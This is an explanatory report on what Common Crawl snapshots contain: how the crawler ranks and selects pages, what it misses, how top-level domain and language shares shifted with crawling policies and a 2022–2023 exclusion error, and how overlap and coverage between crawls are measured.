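# What Common Crawl snapshots contain: websites, registers and quality, and how they change between crawls

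## What a Common Crawl snapshot is and how its contents are counted

Common Crawl is an American non-profit that collects pages from the public web. Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur who had sold an earlier company to Google, founded it in 2007, and his family's foundation still provides most of its money. Common Crawl's *About* puts the archive at more than 10 petabytes, gathered since 2008, and the staff at about 18 people. Roughly once a month, the organisation publishes a new release, called a snapshot, which anyone can download for free from Amazon's servers.

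For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were researchers who needed many web pages and had no crawler of their own. Developers of language models have since become the largest group. A language model acquires much of its ability in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and few organisations can gather that much writing themselves. At least 64% of 47 large models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl, according to a Mozilla Foundation count that the same page cites. Filtered Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) in the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. The contents of the snapshots, and any changes in them from month to month, therefore directly affect what these models were trained on.

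The November 2026 snapshot is named CC-MAIN-2026-47, after the year and the week. The crawler ran from 6 to 19 November and stored 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts and 34.2 million websites, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). A website here means a registered domain, such as wikipedia.org. A host is the full name before the path, so en.wikipedia.org and de.wikipedia.org are two hosts on one website. The average is about 64 pages per website, but the crawler's rules allow some sites thousands of times as many pages as others.

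### How the crawler picks pages

The crawler, CCBot, is an adapted version of the open-source program Apache Nutch. It works through a list of addresses drawn up in advance, rather than following links as it finds them. The organisation draws this list from the CrawlDB, a private database of known addresses. The database held 25 billion addresses in early 2023, according to *Common Crawl* (2023), a talk by Nagel, the organisation's crawl engineer. Before each crawl, the organisation adds about 4 billion links sampled from the previous crawl, 1.5 billion from a quick side crawl that starts at home pages, and 4 billion from sitemaps, the lists of addresses that some sites publish for crawlers.

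That is far more than the crawler could fetch, so each website gets a rank. The measure is harmonic centrality, a score for how close a site lies to all the others in the web's network of links. For every other site u, one counts the fewest link steps d(u, v) that lead from u to the site v, takes one divided by that number, and adds up the results:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

A site with direct links from three sites, and four more sites two steps away, would have a harmonic centrality of 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. PageRank, the better-known measure, gives more weight to links from important sites. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* prefers harmonic centrality because a ring of spam sites that link to one another can inflate their PageRank more easily than their harmonic centrality.

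Nagel described the next stage in a mailing-list reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The program starts with a page score for each address, based on the site's rank. It adds a little for every day since the last fetch, and more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It subtracts a little for every day since the crawler last came across the address, and a further amount if the page turned out to be missing or unchanged. The program drops addresses that score below a threshold, sorts the rest by score and takes them from the top until the website or host has used up its budget. A small number of high-scoring pages therefore get into nearly every snapshot. Addresses that the crawler has not come across for 13 months are removed from the database.

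In 2022 a top-ranked website had a budget of up to 35 million addresses, while one ranked below 64 million, or new to the crawler, had a budget of 1,000. Budgets for websites ranked in between followed a logarithmic scale.

Those numbers are a few years old, but the method seems to be the same. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026), published for the foundation, confirms that harmonic centrality sets the crawl priority. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), also from the foundation, names host budgets, centrality thresholds and deletion cutoffs as the settings that drive selection. The crawler also estimates how often a page changes and returns less and less often to pages that stay the same (Common Crawl, 2026). A page can therefore be missing from a snapshot even though it is still online and was captured in an earlier one.

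### What the crawler cannot reach

The crawler finds pages only through visible links and sitemaps, so it misses any page that appears in neither. It also misses pages that require an account, because it sends no cookies and never logs in. It obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not fetch.

The Common Crawl Foundation denies going behind paywalls, in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Greg Lindahl, its chief technology officer, gave a more exact account in answer to Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*. Some paywalls work only if the visitor's browser runs JavaScript. If such a site has not blocked the crawler in robots.txt, the crawler cannot detect the paywall and can store the article like any other page. Whether a snapshot includes subscription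 journalism therefore depends partly on how the publisher implemented the paywall.

Pages the crawler can reach may also arrive incomplete or not at all. The crawler does not fetch images or video, so a YouTube page yields some metadata and very little text. It cuts off any file at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025). In early 2023, it fetched 3 billion of the 4 billion addresses on its fetch list. Error codes, robots.txt refusals, network problems and breakdowns among cheap rented machines accounted for much of the rest.

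### From a web page to training text

Nagel's slides include the record of a page that the crawler requested on 9 December 2022, the home page of a wiki run by the Nordic Language Processing Laboratory. The crawler's requests come from a data centre in Virginia and set US English as the preferred language, so a multilingual site may return its English version. This is one reason why English may be overrepresented in the snapshots.

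The server's reply went into a WARC file, the raw form of the data. The record holds the address, the time, the server's headers and the full HTML of the page, about 21 kilobytes in this case. The foundation derives two smaller sets of files from the WARC files. WAT files contain metadata and links, and WET files contain plain text. In November 2026 the compressed WARC files totaled 87.78 TiB and the WET files 6.03 TiB, about 7% as much.

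WET extraction removes the code but leaves menus, headers and footers in the text. Some corpus builders instead extract their own text from the WARC files. For instance, the toolkit described in NVIDIA's *Common Crawl* downloads WARC files and runs jusText or another extractor over them. Two corpora made from the same snapshot may therefore contain different text for the same page.

Developers rarely train on a raw snapshot, which contains error messages, duplicates, spam and abuse. Instead, they make or reuse a filtered corpus. Baack's 2024 study *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, which draws on interviews with the foundation's staff, describes the usual steps. Developers keep one language, often English. They drop pages that contain listed words, or delete lines that do not end in a punctuation mark. They train a classifier on text they consider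 good and discard pages that are too unlike that text. They also remove exact or near copies. An English filter would presumably keep the Nordic wiki page, and the punctuation rule would remove its menu. If earlier snapshots contain the same page, a developer who removes copies across all snapshots would keep only one.

The text that remains becomes a document in the corpus. Software splits it into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and the developer mixes the result with text from chosen sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books. How often a kind of writing appears in training depends on its share of this final mixture, which can differ greatly from its share of the snapshot.

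The wiki record also carries two dates almost two years apart. The crawler fetched the page in December 2022, but the server gave its last change as 12 January 2021. A snapshot is dated by when it was crawled, and its text may come from any earlier year. So if a kind of text is more common in the 2024 snapshots than in the 2020 ones, people did not necessarily write more of it in 2024. The server's date is not a reliable guide to when the text was written either. In a 2012 record of Common Crawl's own home page, the "last modified" time matches the time of the server's reply to the second, probably because the server built the page anew for each visitor.

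### Register, topic, format and quality score

The foundation's index records a page's address, language and file type, among other technical details, but not what kind of writing it contains. Researchers add that information afterwards, by hand or with trained models, using several kinds of label that are easy to confuse. Several could apply to the same page, such as a hypothetical article on a garden centre's website about pruning apple trees in winter, with numbered steps and a link to buy secateurs.

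| Label | What it describes | The pruning page |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What the page is about | Gardening |
| Register | The kind of writing, defined by its situation and purpose | Instructions, with a little sales text |
| Format | The type of page | Tutorial |
| Quality score | A number from a rule or trained model that predicts usefulness for training | 3 out of 5 |

A news report about frost in the orchards would share only the topic. A guide to changing a bicycle tyre would share the register and the format. Register and format are closely related, but a single format sometimes contains several registers. For example, the comments in a comment section may be opinion, advice or abuse.

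Unlike the other measures, the quality score depends on what its makers chose as examples of good text. Baack gives the example of Pile-CC, a filtered corpus from the research group EleutherAI. Its classifier learned from pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, and the builders then set the cutoff to get a corpus of the size they needed. The pruning page would score well if it resembled what Reddit users liked, probably even if it recommended the wrong month for pruning.

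### Captures, websites, documents and tokens

The "pages" in the foundation's announcements are captures. A capture is one stored copy of a page in one snapshot. The number of distinct addresses is slightly lower, because redirects sometimes lead the crawler to the same address twice. Nagel put these repeats at about 0.5% in his answer to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*. Distinct content is counted separately, because different addresses can return identical pages. The foundation is sometimes loose about these counts. Its front page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, advertises 3–5 billion new pages a month, but the November 2026 snapshot has 2.20 billion captures, and only 767.9 million of its addresses were new to the archive.

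Counting by website can group many separate blogs into one entry. In an analysis of the April 2026 snapshot, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, notes that blogspot.com appears as a single website although it combines all the blogs on Google's Blogger service. Large blog hosts therefore appear near the top of lists that rank websites.

The choice of unit can turn a ranking upside down. Here is an invented snapshot of 1,000 captures from 100 websites:

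| Kind of page | Websites | Captures | Tokens per page | Share of captures | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 20 | 600 | 250 | 60% | 15% |
| News reports | 10 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Long tutorials | 70 | 100 | 5,500 | 10% | 55% |

Product pages make up 20% of the websites, 60% of the captures and 15% of the tokens. Captures are the natural unit for studying the crawler, while tokens are what a model processes. If half of the product pages are copies and a corpus builder removes them, product pages drop to 43% of the documents and 8% of the tokens, even though neither the web nor the crawler's selection of pages has changed.

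Comparisons over time have the same problem. If news has a smaller share in one snapshot than in an earlier one, publishers may have put less of it online, the crawler may have picked different pages (for example, after a change in the budgets), or the researchers may have used a different extractor, filter or classifier. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

### A sample shaped by choices

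Baack argues that Common Crawl is a sample of the web, rather than a copy of it, and that the sample reflects decisions by a handful of people. In mid-2023 he interviewed the foundation's director and its crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each, and he read mailing-list threads, slides and older interviews. The director called the archive an "academic sampling of the web", and the engineer thought it "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses he knew to exist. People often describe Common Crawl as a copy of the internet, and the foundation has encouraged them. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* offers researchers "a copy of the Internet" near the top, but further down calls the dataset "a sample of the web".

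The ranking is the most consequential decision. A site that few others link to gets a low score, so few or none of its pages are collected. Baack infers that sites of digitally marginalised communities are less likely to be included, and he makes the same point in his longer report for the Mozilla Foundation (2024). The foundation also decides how large a snapshot is. The director explained that the crawl stops at about three billion pages because ten times as many would mean lower-ranked pages and "more junk". That is a judgement about quality, even though the foundation says that it does not curate. It keeps hate speech, for instance, because a researcher may want to measure how common it is, and it leaves the filtering to users. Spam is the exception, and staff intervene by hand when the crawler gets caught in a network of junk sites. This happened in October 2017, when one cluster accounted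 for 56 million pages, or 1.5% of that crawl.

Filtering cannot recover pages that were never selected for crawling. As Paris and colleagues observe, an address the crawler never fetched is missing from every downstream corpus.

The foundation aims for more than "a sample". Common Crawl's statistics pages state that it tries to make each snapshot "representative and diverse", and its executive director, Skrenta (2026), writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should represent the open web in language, community and culture. It is hard to know how anyone would check this. When Behrendt (2022), in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, asked for a rough figure, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that none exists, because servers generate so many pages on the fly, depending on the address, the cookies or the time of day, that there is no "entire" web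 to take a percentage of. Lindahl added that he had once tried and failed to measure how well a search engine's crawler chose its pages, and that he would welcome an independent test of Common Crawl's choices. Nagel had compared his rankings with other public ones and felt unable to say which were better.

Baack's study is strong evidence of how the selection works and what the staff intend by it, but weaker evidence of the results. He did not count pages, and his conclusion about marginalised communities is a plausible inference from the ranking rule; he did not measure whose sites are missing. The interviews also predate some changes. In December 2024 the foundation began inviting speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses for the crawler, the kind of human contribution Baack had recommended.

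## Languages, top-level domains and site prominence in the crawl's own records

Anyone can count much of what a snapshot contains without opening a page, because the index has a row for every capture. The foundation publishes tables based on the index that cover a snapshot's size, file types, languages, largest websites and top-level domains (the last part of a website's name, such as .com or .de). No one has measured how well a snapshot represents the web.

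Recent snapshots have fewer captures but more data than those of a few years ago, according to Common Crawl's release notes for 2020 and 2021, its *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and the November 2026 announcement.

| Snapshot | Captures | Uncompressed size | Average per capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| November/December 2020 | 2.64 billion | 270 TiB | 112 kB |
| July/August 2021 | 3.15 billion | 360 TiB | 126 kB |
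| November 2025 | 2.29 billion | 378 TiB | 181 kB |
| November 2026 | 2.20 billion | 382 TiB | 191 kB |

Common Crawl attributes the changes in page numbers to the supply of addresses, its policy on revisiting pages and operating problems, all of which concern the crawler. The number of websites fell too, from 44.6 million in March 2025 to 34.2 million in November 2026, a drop of 23%, based on adding up the rows of Common Crawl's table. But captures fell by 20% over the same period, so a smaller crawl explains this drop better than websites closing.

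Between November 2025 and November 2026, the compressed WARC files grew from 82.55 to 87.78 TiB, while the extracted text in the WET files shrank from 6.70 to 6.03 TiB. Text per capture fell by about 6%. The extra bytes are presumably scripts, markup and other material that readers don't see.

Many captures have hardly any text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined all 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026, mainly to estimate how much AI-generated text they contain. They sampled about 20,000 websites from each snapshot, picked pages at random within each website, and weighted the results to represent the whole snapshot. After an extractor removed menus and other boilerplate, only 58% of captures had at least 500 characters of main text, with the share ranging from 54.7% to 63.1% across snapshots. An average snapshot of 2.74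 billion captures therefore has about 1.59 billion with enough text for a language model to learn much from.

Those pages have become longer. Pages of 300 words or more made up 49.1% of them in January 2019 and 54.3% in August 2026, while pages of 50 to 149 words fell from 24.3% to 20.6%. It is unclear from these counts whether people are publishing longer pages or the crawler is picking them more often.

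### File types and the size limit

Almost everything in a snapshot is HTML, but the share of PDF files has varied a lot. Common Crawl's *A Look Inside Our 210TB 2012 Web Corpus* (2013) reports that PDFs made up 2.4% of the 2012 archive and HTML 92%. Apache Tika, an open-source project that develops software for reading file formats, counted 4.1 million PDFs in the September 2018 snapshot, or about 0.15%. In April 2026 Hugging Face found tens of millions among 2.19 billion captures, which is around 1% or more. A change in which addresses the crawler fetched seems a much more likely cause than people nearly stopping publishing PDFs in the mid-2010s and then starting again.

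Hugging Face puts HTML's share at about 90% in April 2026. In September 2018 it was 73%, or 99% if one includes XHTML, a stricter variant of HTML. Whether HTML's share has risen or fallen therefore depends on which definition one uses.

The crawler's size limit rose from 1 to 5 MiB in March 2025, which matters mostly for PDFs. Few ordinary web pages come near either limit, but long PDFs do, and a truncated PDF often fails to open because the index that software uses to locate its contents is at the end of the file. Since the change, the crawler has captured PDFs of between 1 and 5 MiB whole. A corpus builder who extracts text from PDFs would therefore find more long reports and manuals from that month on, even if publishers had changed nothing. The larger limit must also account for some of the growth in average capture size, although that growth began well before the change.

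Common Crawl's crawler did not reliably mark cut-off files until 2019, according to *Errata*, the foundation's list of known faults. For snapshots up to CC-MAIN-2019-30, *Errata* advises users to suspect that any file of exactly 1,048,576 bytes was cut off.

### Top-level domains under three crawling policies

The longest series in the official statistics is the share of captures under each top-level domain. Common Crawl reports it by year from 2009, and the 2026 figures cover only the snapshots up to March.

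| Year | .com | .edu | .ru | .de | .uk | .br |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 2015 | 73.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 2017 | 56.5% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 2021 | 44.3% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 2023 | 46.5% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 43.7% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | 41.9% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

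The large swings in top-level domain shares between 2012 and 2017 reflect changes in what Common Crawl collected rather than changes in the web itself. From 2012 to 2015, the share of .com rose by 17 points, and that of .edu, which belongs mostly to American universities, increased more than fivefold. The combined share of European top-level domains fell from 22.8% to 4.7%. Most of these changes had reversed by 2017.

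Common Crawl did change how it chose pages, and Nagel divides the history into three phases. In the first, from 2008 to 2012, the foundation used its own crawler, written by Ahad Rana, which ranked pages by PageRank. The crawler gathered pages for months at a time and produced only three datasets in those years.

In 2013 the foundation switched to Apache Nutch and to addresses from blekko, an American search engine, which donated its ranking and metadata for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. The foundation hoped this data would help it avoid spam, pornography and pages written mainly to please search engines. The crawler fetched only what was on the donated list instead of discovering pages itself. The snapshots of these years therefore reflect blekko's judgment of which sites mattered, which strongly favored .com and .edu.

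The regular donations stopped in early 2015, and the crawler covered a narrower range of pages. In autumn 2016 the foundation began to extend the list of addresses itself, and since 2017 it has ranked websites by harmonic centrality. It calculates the ranking from three monthly crawls and uses it to steer the next three. The 2016 figure for .com, 64.6%, lies between the old level and the new one because the policy changed during that year.

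This makes 2017 a sensible starting point for comparisons, although .com still fell another 6 points by 2018, to 50.1%. Its decline has been slower since then. Asian top-level domains rose from 5.9% in 2018 to 8.9% in 2026, and European ones from 25.8% to 29.7%. Slow shifts like these under one policy could well reflect changes in the web itself, but they could also come from the crawler, because links found in one set of snapshots determine the budgets for the next. If the crawler gradually finds more links to Asian sites, their share could rise even if the Asian web stayed the same size.

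### The exclusion error of 2022 and 2023

The 2023 dip in .uk and .br came instead from a faulty configuration added to the crawler's exclusion list on 22 September 2022 and not corrected until 27 October 2023. Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* explains that the configuration blocked every website whose name ended in one of 23 suffixes, including co.uk, org.uk, com.br, com.au and co.jp. The error affected crawls from CC-MAIN-2022-40 to CC-MAIN-2023-40. The .au share fell from 1.05% in 2021 to 0.41% in 2023 and returned to 1.05% in 2024.

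The error also distorted the shares of domains it did not directly affect. Between 2021 and 2023, .uk, .br, .au and .jp lost about 3.4 percentage points in total. When pages drop out, the shares of the remaining domains rise proportionally, which would lift .com from 44.3% to about 45.9%. Its share reached 46.5%, so most of its apparent recovery came from the loss of those other pages.

For a year, British pages in the snapshots would also have leaned towards academic and official writing. Most British companies use co.uk and many charities use org.uk, while universities and government departments use ac.uk and gov.uk, which were not on the list.

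The timing is especially awkward for research on language models because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of the faulty period. A study that compared snapshots from early 2022 and early 2023 to measure ChatGPT's effect on the web would find a lot of British, Brazilian and Australian business writing missing for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

Most of the other errata concern file formats and would not affect a study of content, but a bug in the WET files from before November 2016 could. The software failed to recognise the character encoding of older pages unless it was UTF-8, now the standard, and so it could garble their text. In 2012 only about half of all documents were in UTF-8. Anyone who runs a language detector on the early WET files would probably find too little text in languages with many accented letters or their own alphabet, followed by an apparent increase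 at the end of 2016.

### Languages

The foundation's language figures start in August 2018, when it began to run the Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2) on every HTML page. CLD2 can identify 160 languages and reports up to three per page, but the official table counts only the first (Common Crawl, 2024). Nagel's slides give the shares by year, though the 2018 figures cover only the last months of that year.

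| Language | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 43.2% | 46.6% |
| Russian | 9.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| German | 5.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Chinese | 5.0% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Japanese | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| French | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Spanish | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Visokay and colleagues used the same labels but grouped the pages differently and counted only those with at least 500 characters of text. English-only pages fell from 39.0% in January 2019 to 35.9% in August 2026. Pages with English and another language rose from 23.9% to 25.0%, and pages without English rose from 35.8% to 37.3%, while the rest had no label.

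The English share of Common Crawl in 2019 can be put at 39%, 44% or 63%, depending on whether "English" means only English, mainly English or at least some English. People who quote a single figure rarely say which definition they are using, and the differences between these figures are far larger than any change over the period.

English gained more than three percentage points between 2020 and 2022 in Nagel's table, so the fall in English-only pages does not seem to have been steady either. The exclusion error cannot explain the gain, because the error began only in September 2022 and removed many English pages. Nagel gives no reason for the gain.

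Nagel suggests why English may be overrepresented throughout. Some multilingual sites serve their English version to an American crawler, and servers near the crawler answer faster, which favours them when time is limited. In his measurements, the crawler needed 0.9 seconds for an average Canadian (.ca) page and almost 2 seconds for a Vietnamese (.vn) one.

The Common Crawl foundation accepts the criticism and writes that, by its own statistics, its data "has always been biased towards English content". Its appeal for addresses in other languages has had a modest response. Vaughan, a principal engineer at the foundation, reports 266 contributions from 67 people, which have added over 4,700 addresses to the seed list since October 2024. These additions will hardly change the overall percentages, because the side crawl that looks for fresh links starts from some 40 million home pages, but they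 could make a visible difference to a language with only a few thousand pages in the archive.

### How reliable the language labels are

All of these figures depend on a program's guess at the language, and such programs make more mistakes on web pages than their published test results suggest. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measures these mistakes with a test built from real web text. The documents came from two Common Crawl snapshots of 2024 and 2025 and from an older multilingual web corpus. More than eighty volunteers who knew the languages highlighted the lines that were actually in their language. The test covers 109 languages and varieties, 78 of them with at least 100 lines.

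The team then ran eight widely used language identifiers on these lines and on five older test sets. The older sets had overestimated accuracy on web text for many languages, and no identifier did well on every kind of text. The usual tests consist of clean prose, such as professional translations or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while a web page may contain sentence fragments, phone numbers and button labels.

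For many small languages, most of the text available for training a language identifier is religious, often a Bible translation. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point to earlier evidence that one of these programs, GlotLID, tends to select religious pages from mixed web text. A corpus builder who relies on it may wrongly conclude that speakers of a language write about little except religion, because the program missed their other writing.

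The volunteers mostly agreed. Of the 67,625 lines labelled by more than one person, only 3.2% received conflicting labels. Over half of the conflicts were over which kind of Arabic a line was in, such as Egyptian or Modern Standard. Others involved stray English. The words "Post a Comment", for example, received five different labels, including Indonesian, Vietnamese and Swahili. Fragments like this are common on non-English sites, and they may be one reason why CLD2 finds English plus another language on a quarter of pages. Many of those pages probably wouldn't seem bilingual to a reader.

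The test's main weakness is that its makers used existing language identifiers to choose the documents, so volunteers never saw text that none of those programs recognised. The makers acknowledge this and argue, reasonably, that they had no practical alternative. Malayalam, a language of southern India, accounts for about 0.02% of pages, so a volunteer who opened pages at random would see around 5,000 for each one in Malayalam. Still, the true error rates could be worse than the test indicates, especially for languages that the programs tend to miss. The results also don't provide a margin of error for the foundation's table, which labels whole pages rather than lines.

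A few wrong labels can badly distort the measured share of a small language, though they hardly matter for English or German. In Nagel's table, Nynorsk, the less common of the two written forms of Norwegian, rises by almost half, from 0.013% in 2018 to 0.019% in 2019. Other Norwegian pages made up 0.32%. If CLD2 had mislabelled just 2% of those as Nynorsk in 2019 and none the year before, the errors alone would explain the whole rise. The program was the same in both years, so its error rate would have jumped only if the pages had changed, for example by having shorter texts or more boilerplate. That is possible, and the table cannot rule it out.

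### Large websites and the six tiers of prominence

No website dominates a snapshot. By Common Crawl's count, the ten largest websites together made up 1.6% of captures in the December 2025 snapshot. The top five were blogspot.com (0.89%), wikipedia.org (0.20%), wordpress.org (0.09%), google.com (0.07%) and the fan-wiki host fandom.com (0.07%).

The ranking bears little relation to how many people use a site. Amazon.com had 201,379 captures, fewer than Utah State University. The foundation warns that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented, because the crawler obeys robots.txt and avoids overloading servers. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so a 14-day crawl could fetch at most about 242,000 pages from any one host. In 2022 there was also a cap of 150,000 addresses per host. YouTube, with 11 hosts, had 273,565 captures. Blogspot gives every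 blog its own host, and its 19.4 million captures came from 243,824 hosts, an average of about 79 each.

Common Crawl captures more pages per site from well-linked institutions than from most other sites. In the March 2025 snapshot, .gov had 0.06% of websites but 0.44% of captures, an average of 470 pages per site. The average was 278 for .edu, 54 for .com and 31 for .cn, the Chinese top-level domain, which had 2.0% of websites but only 1.0% of captures.

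Visokay and colleagues give the most complete account of site prominence. They ranked the websites in each snapshot's link network by PageRank, divided the ranking into six tiers, and compared each tier's share of pages with its share of "exposure", the sum of its sites' PageRank scores. One can think of exposure as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on those sites. The shares below cover pages with at least 500 characters of text, pooled over all 71 snapshots.

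| Tier | Position in the ranking | Share of pages | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | First 0.001% | 4.2% | 30.2% |
| Upper-middle | To 0.01% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Middle | To 0.1% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Lower-middle | To 1% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Bottom | To 10% | 28.3% | 15.4% |
| Tail | Remaining 90% | 38.0% | 21.3% |

The top tier has about 900 websites, including WordPress.org, Vimeo, Mozilla, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union. Universities, national news outlets, established companies and bodies like the Utah Bar Association fill the three middle tiers. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of all websites, most of which belong to small businesses, local groups and private people. Examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

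A site's rank in Common Crawl's link network does not measure its readership. The network includes links to images, fonts and scripts, so a site that supplies a font to a million pages ranks high even if no one ever visits it. Rank also depends on the measure used. In Nagel's slides, Indiana University is 332nd by harmonic centrality, which guides the crawler, but 1,505th by PageRank, which would put it outside a top tier of 900.

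The share of pages is the more relevant column for training, because a model learns from a roofer's page in the same way as from a Harvard page unless the developer filters or weights them differently. By that measure, the snapshots have shifted towards less prominent sites. In August 2026 the top tier had 2.7% of pages, compared with 4.2% over the whole period, and the two lowest tiers had 70.5%, compared with 66.3%. Small sites may be publishing more, the crawler may be spreading its requests across more sites, or prominent sites may be blocking it more often.

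## How much of a snapshot is new

In recent snapshots, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the captures come from addresses the crawler had never fetched before. The September 2026 snapshot had 587.2 million such addresses among 2.17 billion captures, according to Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The number rose to 830.1 million in October, according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), and fell to 767.9 million in November. The table adds figures for June from Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), for 2025 from Vaughan's *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (2025), and for 2020 and 2021 from older Common Crawl release notes.

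| Snapshot | Captures | New addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November/December 2020 | 2.64 billion | 1.4 billion | 53% |
| July/August 2021 | 3.15 billion | 1 billion | 32% |
| July 2025 | 2.42 billion | 763 million | 32% |
| November 2025 | 2.29 billion | 636 million | 28% |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 479 million | 23% |
| September 2026 | 2.17 billion | 587.2 million | 27% |
| October 2026 | 2.16 billion | 830.1 million | 38% |
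| November 2026 | 2.20 billion | 767.9 million | 35% |

An address counts as new if no earlier crawl fetched it, however old the page is. The 41% rise in new addresses from September to October 2026 therefore probably doesn't mean that people published 41% more pages. A ten-year-old article counts as new when a link or a sitemap first leads the crawler to it, and a shop that changes the format of its links gives all its old pages new addresses. A newspaper's front page doesn't count as new, even though its text changes every day, because its address stays the same. The share of new addresses thus depends heavily on the crawler's supply of addresses and on how many of its fetches are revisits. Between late 2020 and mid-2021, the number of new addresses fell by 0.4 billion, while captures of known addresses rose by about 0.9 billion.

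The monthly figures may also be less exact than they look. Common Crawl's statistics pages estimate the number of distinct addresses in the archive with an error of about 1%. Nagel put that number at 70 billion in early 2023, so 1% would be 700 million, about as many as a typical month adds. Subtracting one month's total from the next cancels most of the error, but if the announcements rely on the same estimates, a difference of two or three percentage points between months means little.

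### Two snapshots of a web that stands still

Consecutive snapshots would differ even if nobody published, edited or deleted a page between them, because each crawl fetches only a small part of the addresses in the database. In early 2023, the database held 25 billion known addresses and a crawl successfully fetched 3 billion. Two random draws of that size would share 12% of their addresses.

The crawler chooses pages only partly at random. Its ranking brings some pages back in nearly every crawl, and its revisit rule leaves out pages that rarely change. Common Crawl gives the example of its own website, for which the database lists far more pages as fetched and still fresh than any single crawl collects. The foundation wants successive snapshots to differ so that together they cover more of the web, and it describes the aim as a sample that is "diverse in time".

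Sebastian Nagel (2017) reported on the mailing list that about 18% of the addresses in the July 2017 snapshot had also been in the June snapshot. For the July crawl, the foundation had added 300 million new addresses found within four links of popular home pages and 250 million from sitemaps. The May, June and July snapshots together covered more than 6 billion distinct addresses, over twice as many as July alone.

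The official overlap tables of Common Crawl use a different measure, the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of addresses in both snapshots by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two snapshots of 100 addresses each have 18 in common, the overlap is 18% of each snapshot, but the Jaccard similarity is 18 out of 182 distinct addresses, or about 10%. Anyone comparing published percentages therefore needs to know which measure each one uses.

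The tables also compare content, using a fingerprint of each file. The overlap in content is tiny, close to the 1% error of the estimates. But a fingerprint changes completely when a single character does, so a page that displays the current date counts as different content in each crawl. The tiny overlap is therefore weak evidence that the writing on the pages has changed.

Two snapshots are a poor basis for following a trend on the web. In *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?*, Thompson and Tong (2018) recommend counting in every monthly crawl for at least a year, because the data vary so much and are occasionally unreliable.

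### An urn with one survival rate

A long series of snapshots makes it possible to estimate how much of the overlap comes from the crawler's sampling and how much from turnover. The idea comes from biology. Someone who rings 100 birds, later catches another 100 and finds rings on 20 of them can infer that the second catch contained a fifth of the ringed birds, and so presumably a fifth of all birds, which makes about 500. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, apply this reasoning to crawls and allow for births and deaths between catches. Their model has five steps:

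1. An urn contains N addresses, namely all those that the crawler could fetch under its rules. Each crawl draws M of them at random. The coverage is c = M/N.
2. Between one crawl and the next, a share α of the addresses survives. New addresses replace the others, so N stays the same.
3. Of the M addresses in the first crawl, M·α are still in the urn after one round and M·α^t after t rounds.
4. The later crawl draws each survivor with probability c, so it finds c·M·α^t of them.
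5. Dividing by M gives the share of the first crawl that turns up again:

g(t) = c·α^t

If the web doesn't change, α is 1 and the overlap is c no matter how far apart the crawls are. Otherwise the overlap shrinks by a factor of α every round. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log g(t) = log c + t·log α. A researcher can plot the logarithm of the overlap for every pair of crawls against the time between them, fit a line, and get α from its slope and c from its value at t = 0.

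The first test used the German Academic Web, an archive of 15 crawls made between 2013 and 2021. Each crawl started from the sites of about 150 universities and stopped after about 100 million records. The line fitted the data well (R² = 0.95). It gave a survival rate of 73% a year and a coverage of 46%, which would mean a pool of about 217 million addresses.

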